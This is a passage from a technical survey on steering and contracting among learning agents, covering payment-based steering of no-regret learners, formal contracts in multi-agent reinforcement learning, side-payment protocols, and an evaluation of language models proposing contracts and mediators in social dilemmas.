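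*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the designer knows the agents' utility functions. Trying different payments until an agent changes its action fails to identify the utilities of no-regret learners. If an agent has so far earned $K$ more than any single action would have earned, it can behave arbitrarily for roughly $K$ rounds without breaking its no-regret guarantee, so its response to a new payment may reveal nothing about its utilities.

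Their method estimates the differences between an agent's payoffs by adjusting payments in response to its choices. Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 0.8 and 0.2 to it. The designer starts by offering 1 for each. Every round, she lowers the payment for the action the agent plays and raises the other, keeping their total at 2. Over many rounds the average payments approach 0.7 and 1.3, which make both actions worth 1.5 in total. From the gap between the payments, she can infer that the first action is worth 0.6 more to the agent. She never learns the payoffs themselves, but she doesn't need to, because incentives depend only on the differences.

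When there are several agents, she studies one at a time. She sends each of the others a signal naming an action and pays them 2 each for obeying it, then repeats this for every combination of their actions. Ten agents with two actions each would need 5,120 such experiments. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of action combinations, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about as many rounds as there are combinations.

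Once the designer has estimated the game, she computes the outcome that is best for her after payments and steers the agents towards it, paying a little extra to cover errors in her estimates. Her payments no longer have to shrink to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a designer who values joint cooperation at more than 2 per round could pay for it indefinitely. The gap between her average result and the best possible shrinks at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, and against some no-regret learners she couldn't do better in the long run even if she knew the game from the start.

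*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) extends the idea to very large populations, where the rewards and the effects of actions on what happens next are unknown. The total payment exceeds that of a baseline that keeps the target a stable equilibrium, but the excess grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) uses a similar two-stage approach for a single agent, first estimating the payments needed and then steering with them.

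*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) drops the no-regret assumption and instead assumes that agents give more weight to recent experience. The designer doesn't know their exact learning rule and can't reset them, so she has to discover the rule and steer the agents in a single run.

### What contracts lose when learners don't settle

If every agent's average regret is close to zero, the distribution of their joint play over time is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a distribution over joint actions where no agent would gain by always playing one fixed action instead. No-regret learning therefore leads to the set of these equilibria.

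The agents don't have to settle on one combination of actions. In the investment game, two agents could both invest in even rounds and both stay out in odd rounds, each earning 1 on average. If one agent always invested while the other kept alternating, it would earn 0.5 on average, and if it never invested, it would earn 0, so neither agent has any regret.

Steering payments can rule out such patterns, but only when the designer sees the agents' actions, and many contracts depend on results alone. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, study a designer who gives each agent a fixed share of the total reward and keeps the rest, while agents bear the cost of their own actions. Earlier work mostly designed these contracts for pure Nash equilibria, in which nobody randomises. A designer facing learners therefore needs to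 know how much she could lose by relying on this simplification.

The lifting theorem applies to submodular rewards, where an action adds less the more the agents are already doing, and to a broader class called XOS. For any contract and any coarse correlated equilibrium under it, another contract has a pure equilibrium that gives the designer at least a constant fraction of the profit from the original equilibrium. The fraction is at least 1/112 in the proof.

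Dütting and colleagues construct the new contract in one of three ways:

- If one agent holds more than three quarters of the reward and also produces nearly all of it, the designer contracts with that agent alone.
- If an agent holds that much but contributes too little, she drops it and doubles the other agents' shares.
- If no agent holds more than three quarters, she splits the agents into two groups with at most three quarters each, keeps the more productive group and raises its shares by a sixth.

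The last two cases rely on the following lemma. If every agent in a group would rather take part than do nothing, multiplying their shares by $\gamma>1$ creates a pure equilibrium that produces at least $1-1/\gamma$ of the group's original reward.

Under a contract with a good pure equilibrium, learning agents may still end up in a worse coarse correlated equilibrium. For submodular rewards, the robustness theorem gives an algorithm that changes the contract so that every coarse correlated equilibrium earns the designer a constant fraction of the profit she expected from the pure equilibrium.

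Its main tool is again to raise the shares. If the designer slightly more than doubles them, every coarse correlated equilibrium produces at least a quarter of the original reward. Suppose she had been giving away 30% of the reward and keeping 70%. She now keeps just under 40% of a reward that may be only a quarter as large, so she is guaranteed only about one seventh of her planned profit, though the learners may do much better. If the original shares added up to half or more, doubling them would leave her nothing, and she would need the full algorithm.

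The results depend heavily on how the agents' work combines. No comparable robustness guarantee covers every XOS reward, and for rewards outside that class, even the gap between the best equilibria of different types can grow with the number of agents or be unbounded. When agents make one another more productive and each only decides whether to act, the best coarse correlated equilibrium is no better for the designer than the best pure one. But bad equilibria can still arise, such as the one in which everyone shirks.

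### Agents that plan ahead

Regret doesn't account for how the other agents, or the designer, would have reacted to a different action. An agent that plans ahead may accept high regret because it gains more from how they react to its actions.

Such agents can exploit the one-shot construction, because it pays the most to an agent that obeys while another disobeys. In the example of the two agents choosing between a fast and a slow provider, the target assigns agent 1 to the fast one for a payoff of 6 and agent 2 to the slow one for a payoff of 4. Scaling the payments to payoffs of up to 6 raises the bonus from 0.1 to 0.6 and makes the larger payment 6.6. If both agents obey, agent 1 receives 6.6 in total and agent 2 receives 4.6.

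Suppose both agents instead choose the fast provider in two rounds out of three and the slow one in the third. Agent 1 receives a payment of 6.6 in each fast round, and agent 2 receives the same payment in each slow round. Their average payoffs rise to about 7.1 and 4.9, while the designer pays 6.6 every round instead of 1.2. Agent 1 adds 4.6 to its regret in every slow round, so a no-regret learner would not continue this pattern. Patient agents could sustain it if each threatened to return to obeying as soon as the other deviated.

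The smaller promises of 1.1 and 4.1 from the previous section would remove this opportunity, but the designer can set promises this precisely only if she knows the payoffs.

If the designer has to learn the payoffs, agents can also mislead her. An agent that acts as if it dislikes the target action will seem to need a larger payment, which the designer may then make in every remaining round. *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Contracts with Non-Myopic Agents* (2024) identifies such deception as a central difficulty in learning to set incentives. *Learning to Lead* (2025) considers an agent that can distort both its actions and its reports but values later rewards less than immediate ones. This impatience helps the designer because it limits how much the agent will give up now to influence later payments.

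Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, calculate the damage for one designer and one agent with quadratic costs. The designer estimates a private characteristic of the agent from noisy observations of its actions, and bases its incentives on the estimate. The agent would almost always prefer her estimate to be wrong in a particular direction, so it may depart from its best immediate response to shift it. If $C_T$ limits the total squared size of these departures, up to a constant, the best guarantee that any learning method in their model can give is a total loss of order

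$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T,T\}\}.$$

If the agent never manipulates, the designer's total loss over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$, so her average loss per round approaches zero. If the agent's manipulation budget grows like $\sqrt{T}$, her total loss also grows like $\sqrt{T}$, and her average loss still approaches zero. But if the agent can manipulate by a constant amount every round, she may never get close to the result she would achieve with full information.

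But some manipulation can help the designer. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which her learning method is biased and the agent's distortion partly cancels the bias. A small manipulation budget then reduces her loss, while a larger one increases it.

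## Binding contracts between reinforcement learning agents

A designer who rewards agents for good behaviour needs a budget, and she has to know the agents' payoffs or learn them from agents that may mislead her. She can avoid both problems if the agents transfer reward to each other. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), agents can sign a formal contract before they play. The contract specifies transfers of reward between them that depend on states and actions and sum to zero. The designer contributes no reward, but she chooses which contracts the agents can write and enforces the transfers.

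### How a contract changes the game

The setting is a Markov game, which moves through a series of states. In each state, the agents' actions determine their rewards and the next state. Haupt and colleagues add a negotiation before the first move. One agent proposes a contract, and any agent can veto it. After a veto, the agents play the original game. If they all accept, agent $i$'s reward for the joint action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

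$$r_i(s,a)+\theta_i(s,a),\qquad \sum_i\theta_i(s,a)=0,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the transfer that agent $i$ receives, or pays if it is negative. The agents can still take any action, but the contract changes what each action earns them.

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an earlier version of the work, illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma and a contract under which a defector transfers 1.5 units of reward to the other agent. With the payoffs used earlier, the contract produces the following game.

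| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating now earns an agent 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other does, so both cooperate and get −1. Each agent gains 1 by signing, and neither pays the fine.

Any fine above 1 would work. Promised payments cost the designer 2 for the same result because they can't be used to punish defection, whereas under the contract both agents have agreed to the fine.

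### Why every equilibrium is optimal

The proposer, here the row agent, can do better than −1 by adding a signing fee of 1, which the column agent pays whatever happens in the game. The fee doesn't affect which action is better, so both agents still cooperate. The column agent now gets −2, the same as if it had refused, and the row agent gets 0, which gives it the whole gain of 2.

The main theorem depends on this advantage. It applies to Markov games in which the agents observe the full state and can write a rich enough range of contracts. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracting is then socially optimal, meaning the agents earn the highest possible total reward.

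To see why, let $W^*$ be that highest total, let $d_i$ be what agent $i$ would get in the original game after a veto, and let agent 1 be the proposer. Agent 1 can write a contract that fines any agent for leaving the best joint plan and shares the fine among the others, with each share larger than any harm the deviation could do to the agent receiving it. An agent that keeps to the plan then gets at least its planned reward, whatever the others do. These guaranteed rewards add up to $W^*$, and transfers can't raise the total, so every equilibrium under the contract achieves exactly $W^*$.

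The fine has to be large enough to compensate the victims, which can require a larger fine than making cooperation dominant in a single round. Suppose the agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly under a contract with a fine of 1.5, and value a payoff in the next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now. They could plan to both defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards, restarting the plan if only one of them defects in the first round. This plan is worth −11 to each agent. An agent that instead cooperates in the first round gets −1.5 + 0.9 × (−11) = −11.4, so the plan is an equilibrium, although cooperating from the start would give both agents −10. A fine of 2 removes this equilibrium because an agent that always cooperates then gets at least −1 in every round.

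Agent 1 next has to get the contract accepted. It can set signing fees, or payments in the other direction, so that every other agent $i$ ends up with $d_i+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive amount. Each of them then does better by accepting, and agent 1 keeps

$$W^*-\sum_{i\ge 2}(d_i+\varepsilon).$$

Agent 1 can make $\varepsilon$ as small as it likes, so it gets at least $W^*-\sum_{i\ge2}d_i$ in every equilibrium. Every other agent $i$ gets at least $d_i$, because it could use its veto. These minimums add up to $W^*$, so every equilibrium is socially optimal.

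In equilibrium, the other agents get exactly $d_i$, so they are indifferent between accepting and refusing. If the contract creates a gain, they must still accept. Suppose they refused at exactly $d_i$. Agent 1 would then gain by offering slightly more, but half of any extra amount would also be enough, so it would have no best offer. Refusing at $d_i$ therefore can't be part of an equilibrium. If the contract creates no gain, the original game is already socially optimal and the vote doesn't matter.

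This argument doesn't apply to a column agent that learns only from its own payoffs, so the row agent would have to learn to charge it a little less than 1, for example 0.9.

The voting rule can also lead agents to refuse a contract that would benefit them all. If agents vote simultaneously and each expects another to refuse, no agent can change the result by changing its own vote, so an agent loses nothing by refusing. Everyone refusing is then an equilibrium of the vote, and the conference proof does not seem to exclude it. Agents that learned to refuse in this way would never experience the contract. A designer could prevent this by having the agents vote in turn and see the earlier votes. The last agent to vote on an otherwise accepted contract would then know that its vote was decisive, and the agents before it could foresee its answer.

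### Who gets the gain

Social optimality concerns only the total reward, so the theorem allows the proposer to take everything. In the prisoner's dilemma, a designer could choose the proposer by coin flip. Each agent would then get 0 half the time and −2 the other half, averaging −1. The designer could also rule out signing fees and let the agents choose only the size of the fine. Every contract that leads to cooperation would then give both agents −1.

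Ruling out fees can prevent useful contracts when the agents' positions differ. Suppose a car would lose 1 by letting an ambulance pass, and the ambulance would gain 10. Without a fee, the car would veto any contract that made it give way. If the ambulance proposes the contract, it has to offer the car only slightly more than 1, but if the car proposes, it can ask for almost 10.

The theorem also needs a single proposer, and *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* gives an example in which two proposers break the result. To see how this can happen, suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma takes effect only if both agents propose the same one, and each proposes the version that gives it the whole gain. The proposals don't match, so both agents defect and get −2. Neither gains by switching to the other's proposal, which would also leave it with −2. A single proposer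 keeps any increase in the total payoff, but when there are two, each may give up some of the total for a larger share.

### What a contract has to detect

To fine an agent for leaving the plan, the contract has to identify which agent left it. This condition, called detectable deviations, is easy to meet if the contract can refer to recorded actions. If it can refer only to states, the change from one state to the next has to show which agent deviated.

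Suppose two robots share a corridor and one of them spills oil. The state shows the oil but not which robot spilled it. A contract can't fine both robots, because its transfers must sum to zero and there is no third agent to receive the money. It could make one robot pay the other after every spill, but the robot receiving the payment would then have a reason to cause spills.

When changes of state do reveal deviations, a contract can specify a transfer for each pair of states before and after a move. With $|S|$ states, there are $|S|^2$ such pairs. Two robots that can share a square on a 10-by-10 grid have 10,000 combinations of positions, which gives 100 million pairs. The theorem guarantees that a good contract exists among all such contracts, but a learning agent could try only a small fraction of them.

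The journal version by Haupt and colleagues extends the theory to smaller contract spaces and to games in which agents see only part of the state. In these settings, richer contract spaces still lead to higher welfare, although the optimum may be unattainable. The designer therefore faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because a larger space may contain a better contract but gives the agents more to explore before they find it.

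### Practising before negotiating

Standard reinforcement learning could train agents on the whole augmented game, including the proposal and the vote, but an agent can't judge a contract until it and the other agents have learned to play under it.

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example of the problem. Untrained agents that pick actions at random average −1.5 each, both in the original game and under the contract with the fine. The contract only moves reward between them, so the total can't rise until their behaviour changes. If the contract includes the signing fee of 1, the column agent's average falls to −2.5, and it would learn to refuse the contract. The agents would then gain no more experience of the contract and never discover that it leads to cooperation.

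In a longer game, the agents may need thousands of attempts to learn how a contract changes the best way to play. Meanwhile, the proposer keeps trying different contracts and the other agents change how they vote, so the value of signing shifts.

Haupt and colleagues address this with Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA. It borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent trains with many weightings of its goals and can later act on whichever weighting someone chooses. MOCA treats each contract as a different objective. The agents first train under contracts drawn from the whole contract space, with the terms of the current contract as part of their input. They then learn which contracts to propose and accept, using what they know about how play unfolds under each one.

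MOCA requires more control over agents than the contracting rule alone does, because somebody has to run their training and have them practise under contracts they might have refused. A designer who opens a platform to agents that other people have trained can offer them contracts but can't make them practise.

### Five social dilemmas

The experiments in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* cover two games with a single move and three with many moves, played by groups of two, four or eight agents. The paper gives the length of training in the longer games as 10 million steps in one place and 5 million in another.

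| Environment | What goes wrong without a contract | What the contract does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each agent gains by defecting | Defectors pay the others |
| Public Goods | Each agent keeps its money and shares in what others contribute | Agents that hold money back pay the others |
| Harvest | Agents eat apples so fast that the apples stop growing back | Agents that pick where few apples remain pay the others |
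| Cleanup | Apples need a clean river, but cleaning earns nothing | The others pay agents that clean |
| Emergency Merge | Cars block an ambulance at a merge | The ambulance pays cars that let it through |

In each environment, the researchers chose the form of the contract and let the agents set the size of the transfer. The right size can depend on the number of agents. Suppose a public fund multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally. With two agents, an agent gets back 0.75 of each unit it contributes, so a fine above 0.25 per unit held back is enough to make it contribute. The fine has to exceed 0.625 with four agents and 0.8125 with eight.

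Agents trained with MOCA generally earned a higher total reward than agents trained separately without contracts. In the harder environments, ordinary training on the augmented game did not produce this improvement. The results were less clear-cut in Public Goods and in Harvest with two agents. In Harvest, this is probably because two agents deplete the apples less than four or eight do, so a contract has less damage to prevent.

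These results are evidence that learning agents can find a suitable transfer once someone has identified the behaviour that needs one. They don't show that agents could work out that the problem in Harvest is picking from depleted patches, because the researchers already knew this and built it into the contract space. In a less familiar environment, the designer might fine a harmless behaviour or reward one that agents can fake. For example, if agents could add waste to the river, paying them for each piece they removed would give them a reason to add more.

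Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, automate part of this work with Bayesian optimisation. Their method searches for contracts that are both feasible and good for the group. It fits a statistical model to the contracts tried so far and uses it to choose the next one, based on how much that trial should reveal about the best trade-offs between these two goals. They report better coordination and higher system-level rewards in social dilemma environments. A person, or perhaps a language model, still has to describe the possible contracts.

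All the experiments also assume that breach is impossible, because the simulator carries out the transfers and can deduct any fine from an agent's reward. An agent that trades with real money may be unable to pay a fine large enough to compensate everyone it could harm. The others would then lose the protection the proof relies on, even if they had correctly identified the deviator.

### Gifts and commitments to actions

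Agents can also transfer reward without a contract through gifting, in which an agent can choose during play to give some of its reward to another agent. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the giver loses the full value of the gift, and the recipient isn't obliged to cooperate. If the agents give after they act, the gift comes too late to affect behaviour. If they give before they act, the recipient still earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. A self-interested agent therefore has no reason to give.

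Gifts can help in repeated play if agents learn that cooperating earns them gifts and that their own gifts lead others to cooperate. But both agents have to learn this at about the same time, and either can stop giving at any point. A contract makes the transfer conditional on cooperation from the start, so each agent's reward for cooperating doesn't depend on the other's willingness to keep giving.

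Agents could instead commit directly to actions, such as both cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. In Harvest, however, they would have to commit to a long sequence of moves before knowing where the apples will grow, or negotiate again at every step. A contract about depleted patches applies wherever those patches appear and leaves agents free to choose their route. It can also compensate an agent that loses by cooperating, whereas a commitment to actions doesn't change the payoffs. For example, the ambulance can compensate a car for waiting, but the car has no reason to commit to waiting without compensation.

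### Promises that need no consent

Contracts require every agent's consent, but *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies binding offers of payment that no agent can refuse. Before playing, each agent can offer to pay others amounts that depend on what everyone does, and all offers take effect at once. The outcome may be inefficient even though the agents have complete information and contracting is free.

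Such offers can solve the prisoner's dilemma. If each agent promises the other 1.1 for cooperating, cooperation becomes the dominant strategy for both. But *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows how an offer can backfire in a version of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and choose whether to swerve.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
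| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, which the agents get when the row agent swerves and the column agent goes straight. If the row agent promises to pay 20 when this happens, that outcome gives it −19, which is worse than the −10 from crashing. Going straight is then dominant for the row agent, so the column agent does best to swerve. The row agent raises its own payoff from 1 to 2 without paying anything, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

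The column agent can secure a payoff of 2 for itself by making the same kind of promise. If both agents did this, going straight would be dominant for both and they would crash.

*Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) explains Jackson and Wilkie's condition for an equilibrium of the original game to survive these offers in two-player games. The equilibrium must give each player more than its solo payoff, which is roughly what the player could secure if it alone could make offers. In this game, each agent's solo payoff is 2. The two equilibria without randomisation pay 1 and 2, or 2 and 0, so neither survives. No outcome could give both agents their solo payoffs, because these add up to 4 and the highest total is 3.

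A veto prevents the row agent's trick. If the agents would otherwise reach the outcome that pays 1 and 2, the column agent would refuse a contract containing the promise of 20, because signing would reduce its payoff from 2 to 0. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) describes an extension by Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva that also lets players sign or reject proposals, which can include punishments as well as rewards.

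Chicken also shows that the formal contracting theorem depends on how the agents expect to play after a proposal is refused. Suppose both agents expect the row agent to go straight and the column agent to swerve if no one proposes a contract, but expect the opposite if the column agent refuses a proposal. The column agent can then get 2 by refusing, so it accepts only contracts that give it at least 2. These leave at most 1 for the row agent, which can get 2 by proposing nothing. The row agent therefore makes no proposal, and the agents earn a total of 2 when they could have earned 3.

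The proof rules this out only if play after a refusal doesn't depend on which contract the agents refused, or on whether anyone proposed one. Agents satisfy this condition if their actions depend only on the current state and the contract in force, but they may not if they remember the negotiation.

### Commitments in small steps

Geffner and colleagues try to restore efficiency without giving agents a permanent veto. They first consider a rollback vote, in which any agent can cancel all the promises before play begins. This would work much like the veto in formal contracting and would allow any division of the highest total that leaves every agent better off than in an equilibrium of the original game. But they consider it unrealistic in most settings because it lets agents cancel binding contracts made by others. This objection is weaker for artificial agents on a shared platform, where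 the designer can stop promises from taking effect until every agent has approved them.

Their own protocol limits how much each agent can promise in one round. After each round, the agents see the new promises and vote on whether to continue. If any agent votes to stop, the agents play the game with all the promises made so far.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

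The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose A, although both choosing B would give the highest total, 7. In a single round of offers, the row agent could promise the column agent slightly more than 1 if both choose B. This would make both choosing B an equilibrium, but it would leave the column agent with almost −2, worse than its original 0.

With a limit of 1 per round, the agents can reach a better division. The row agent promises 1 more in each of six rounds, which changes the payoffs for joint B from 10 and −3 to 4 and 3. The agents then stop and choose B. If either deviates, they stop immediately and choose A. An agent that switches away from joint A on its own loses 2, so a single promise of up to 1 can't make switching worthwhile. Both agents therefore know that deviating would leave neither with more than about 0.

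Geffner and colleagues prove that this approach works for any finite game with a non-degenerate equilibrium, roughly one that survives small changes in the payoffs. If the limit is small enough, the agents can divide the highest total payoff in any way that makes each of them strictly better off than in that equilibrium. Under the formal contracting theorem, by contrast, one proposer gets the whole gain.

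The condition on the equilibrium is necessary. In one example, two agents get 5 each at an equilibrium and could get 6 each with a different outcome. But the row agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and another one, so a tiny promise can make the other action dominant. This forces an outcome that gives the row agent at least 9 and the column agent about 2. The row agent would never give up that outcome for a share of the better total.

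Agents can sometimes cooperate even if they can't transfer reward to each other and can only promise to destroy some of their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent could promise, in small steps, to destroy a total of 1.1 of its reward if it defects while the other cooperates. An agent that defected against a cooperator would then receive −1.1 instead of 0, so joint cooperation would become an equilibrium, and neither agent would destroy any reward. A second theorem by Geffner and colleagues generalises this to any outcome that every agent strictly prefers to an existing equilibrium.

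These theorems establish partial implementation, meaning that some equilibrium is optimal, whereas formal contracting is designed to make every equilibrium optimal. In the prisoner's dilemma with promises to destroy reward, joint defection remains an equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not find such elaborate plans by themselves, may disagree about how to divide the gain, and may reach new inefficient equilibria during the negotiation. They suggest a default division, such as equal shares, and point out that any agent can stop after the first round, when the promises are still small. They also cite evidence that people tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their interests align.

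That evidence doesn't directly apply to agents that learn by trial and error. With a limit of 0.1, the example above would take 60 rounds of promises, and the agents would benefit only if they reached the end and both chose B. An agent that experimented at random would usually break the sequence long before then. In the general construction, the number of rounds grows with the number of agents, the number of actions and the size of the payoffs, and is inversely proportional to the limit.

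The order of the offers can also affect the result. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who take turns making offers can sustain some efficient outcomes that simultaneous offers can't. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) extends the comparison to games in which one player has information and the other makes the decision, with separate cases for one-sided promises, simultaneous promises and each order of sequential promises. Since the players fund these payments themselves, a promise has to change the other player's behaviour and still be worthwhile for the player making it.

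## Contracts and mediators proposed by language models in social dilemmas

In the reinforcement learning experiments, researchers chose the form of each contract, and the agents needed practice before they could judge it. A language model can read the rules of a game and the terms of a contract, so it might write a useful contract for a game it has never played. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models in four social dilemmas. The agents proposed contracts and voted on them, and did the same with mediators, which are third parties that act for any agent that delegates its move. For comparison, the same models played the games with repeated rounds and with reputations.

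### The games and the players

The prisoner's dilemma in these tests is the one used earlier with 3 added to every payoff. Joint cooperation pays 2 each and joint defection pays 1 each. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The other dilemmas are:

- **Public goods.** Three agents each keep or contribute 1 unit. The contributions grow by half and all three agents share them equally, so a contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own unit. Each agent gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.
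- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each agent gets that number. Otherwise, the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Naming 4 against 5 earns 6, so each agent wants to undercut the other slightly, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.
- **Trust.** An investor that has already put 1 unit into a business decides whether to add 4 more. The business quadruples the money and decides whether to share it equally, without seeing the investor's choice. If the investor adds the money and the business shares, each gets 10. But the business would get 20 by keeping everything, so an investor that foresees this adds nothing, and both end up with 4.

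The prompts told each model to maximise its own total points. The prompts left out the names of the games and labelled the actions with codes such as A0 and A1. Each model gave a probability for every action, and the program drew the model's action from those probabilities.

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Under most rules, every combination of models played each game three times. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

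With no added rule, the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its money about 80% of the time.

### How the agents choose a rule

Under repetition, the agents play with the same partners and see the last three rounds. Each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma knows that its partner will answer a defection with at least three rounds of defection. It gains 1 by defecting now, but can expect to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 over those rounds.

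Under the reputation mechanism, each agent meets new partners every round and sees how they played recently. A fuller version also shows how each partner's previous partners had behaved, which helps the agent tell whether a partner defected to punish someone or to take advantage of a cooperator.

For mediation and contracts, each agent first proposes a mediator or a contract. A mediator proposal specifies which action the mediator will play for the agents that delegate to it, depending on how many do. A contract proposal assigns a whole number to each action, the amount that an agent taking that action receives from the others or pays to them.

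The agents then see all the proposals and approve as many as they like. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and the program breaks ties at random. Each agent can delegate to a winning mediator or act for itself, but a winning contract takes effect only if every agent signs it.

The vote leaves the agents with one proposal to consider. If every mediator stayed available, two agents could delegate to different mediators that had identical plans, and each mediator would have only one delegator.

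### A mediator in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the winning mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating becomes a third action.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 1 more if the other agent also delegates. It always earns more than cooperating. Agents that avoid dominated strategies will therefore both delegate and get 2 each, without any payment from the designer or between the agents.

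When only one agent delegates, the mediator has to defect on that agent's behalf. If it cooperated instead, an agent could get a payoff of 3 by defecting against a delegator, and defection would be dominant again.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to delegate to the mediator. A signed contract can remove this equilibrium by fining defectors.

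This difference would matter to agents that learn by trial and error. Suppose two Q-learners have settled on defecting, but each picks one of the three actions at random in 10% of rounds. Each then delegates in one round out of 30, so the other earns only about 0.03 more per round by delegating than by defecting. Under a contract with a fine of 2, an agent earns 1 more by cooperating than by defecting, which is much easier to detect.

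In the traveller's dilemma and the trust game, no mediator of this kind can make delegating dominant. For example, a mediator in the traveller's dilemma might name 5 for each agent if both delegate, and 2 for the delegator if only one does. It is then an equilibrium for both to delegate, and each gets 5. But if the other agent names 5 without delegating, a delegator gets 4, and it would have got 6 by naming 4 itself.

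### A good equilibrium among others

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four kinds of rule. If a combination of actions gives every agent a strictly higher payoff than some Nash equilibrium of the original game, then the game with mediation or contracts has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the agents get the payoffs of that combination. The same is true of repetition and the fuller version of reputation if the chance of another round is high enough.

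For mediation, the proof uses a mediator that plays the preferred actions if every agent delegates to it. Otherwise, it plays the original equilibrium actions for the agents that did delegate. Every agent proposes this mediator, approves only this one, and delegates to it if it wins. If a different mediator wins, the agents ignore it and play the original equilibrium. For contracts, each agent that takes its assigned action collects a large sum from every other agent. These payments cancel out when everyone complies.

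The theorem establishes partial implementation, meaning that the intended outcome is an equilibrium but not necessarily the only one. The agents in the proof already share a plan, and they could equally share a worse one. For example, it is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium if every agent defects and refuses every contract, since no agent can bring a contract into force alone. The result for contracts with a single proposer rules out such outcomes, but it requires stronger assumptions about how agents respond to a proposal.

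The experiments also do not quite meet the conditions of the theorem for repetition and reputation, because the agents see only three rounds of history. For these versions, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that a good Nash equilibrium exists, and that equilibrium may depend on threats that agents would not want to carry out.

### The scores

To compare the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The table gives the average across the six models. The scores for individual games come from applying the same scale to the published payoffs.

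| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| Reputation, basic version | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 ± 0.14 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 ± 0.14 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 ± 0.08 |
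| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 ± 0.04 |

The margins are standard errors across the four games, so they reflect how much a rule's success depends on the game. Contracts did well in all four. Repetition was the best rule in the trust game but did poorly in public goods and the traveller's dilemma.

Almost all of the gap between contracts and mediation comes from public goods. This may be because a mediator that supports full cooperation there has to stop contributing if any of the three agents stays out. If it kept contributing for the other two, the outsider would get 2, more than the 1.5 it gets by joining. A single unreliable agent therefore ends cooperation for everyone. Under a signed contract, an agent that fails to contribute pays the others, and they still do best by contributing.

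Reputation gave the weakest results, and showing agents more history made the results worse. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round.

### When better-scoring models spread

These averages give every model equal weight, but users may switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues study this with replicator dynamics, a standard way to simulate selection. They start with equal shares of the six models and run 1,000 steps. At each step, a model's share grows faster the more it earns against the current mix.

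Without an added rule, selection lowers the average score from 0.07 to 0.02, because it removes GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperates. With an added rule, selection instead raises the average, to 0.99 under repetition and to almost exactly 1 under mediation and contracts. The calculation needs the payoffs from each pairing of models, so it can't cover reputation, where partners keep changing.

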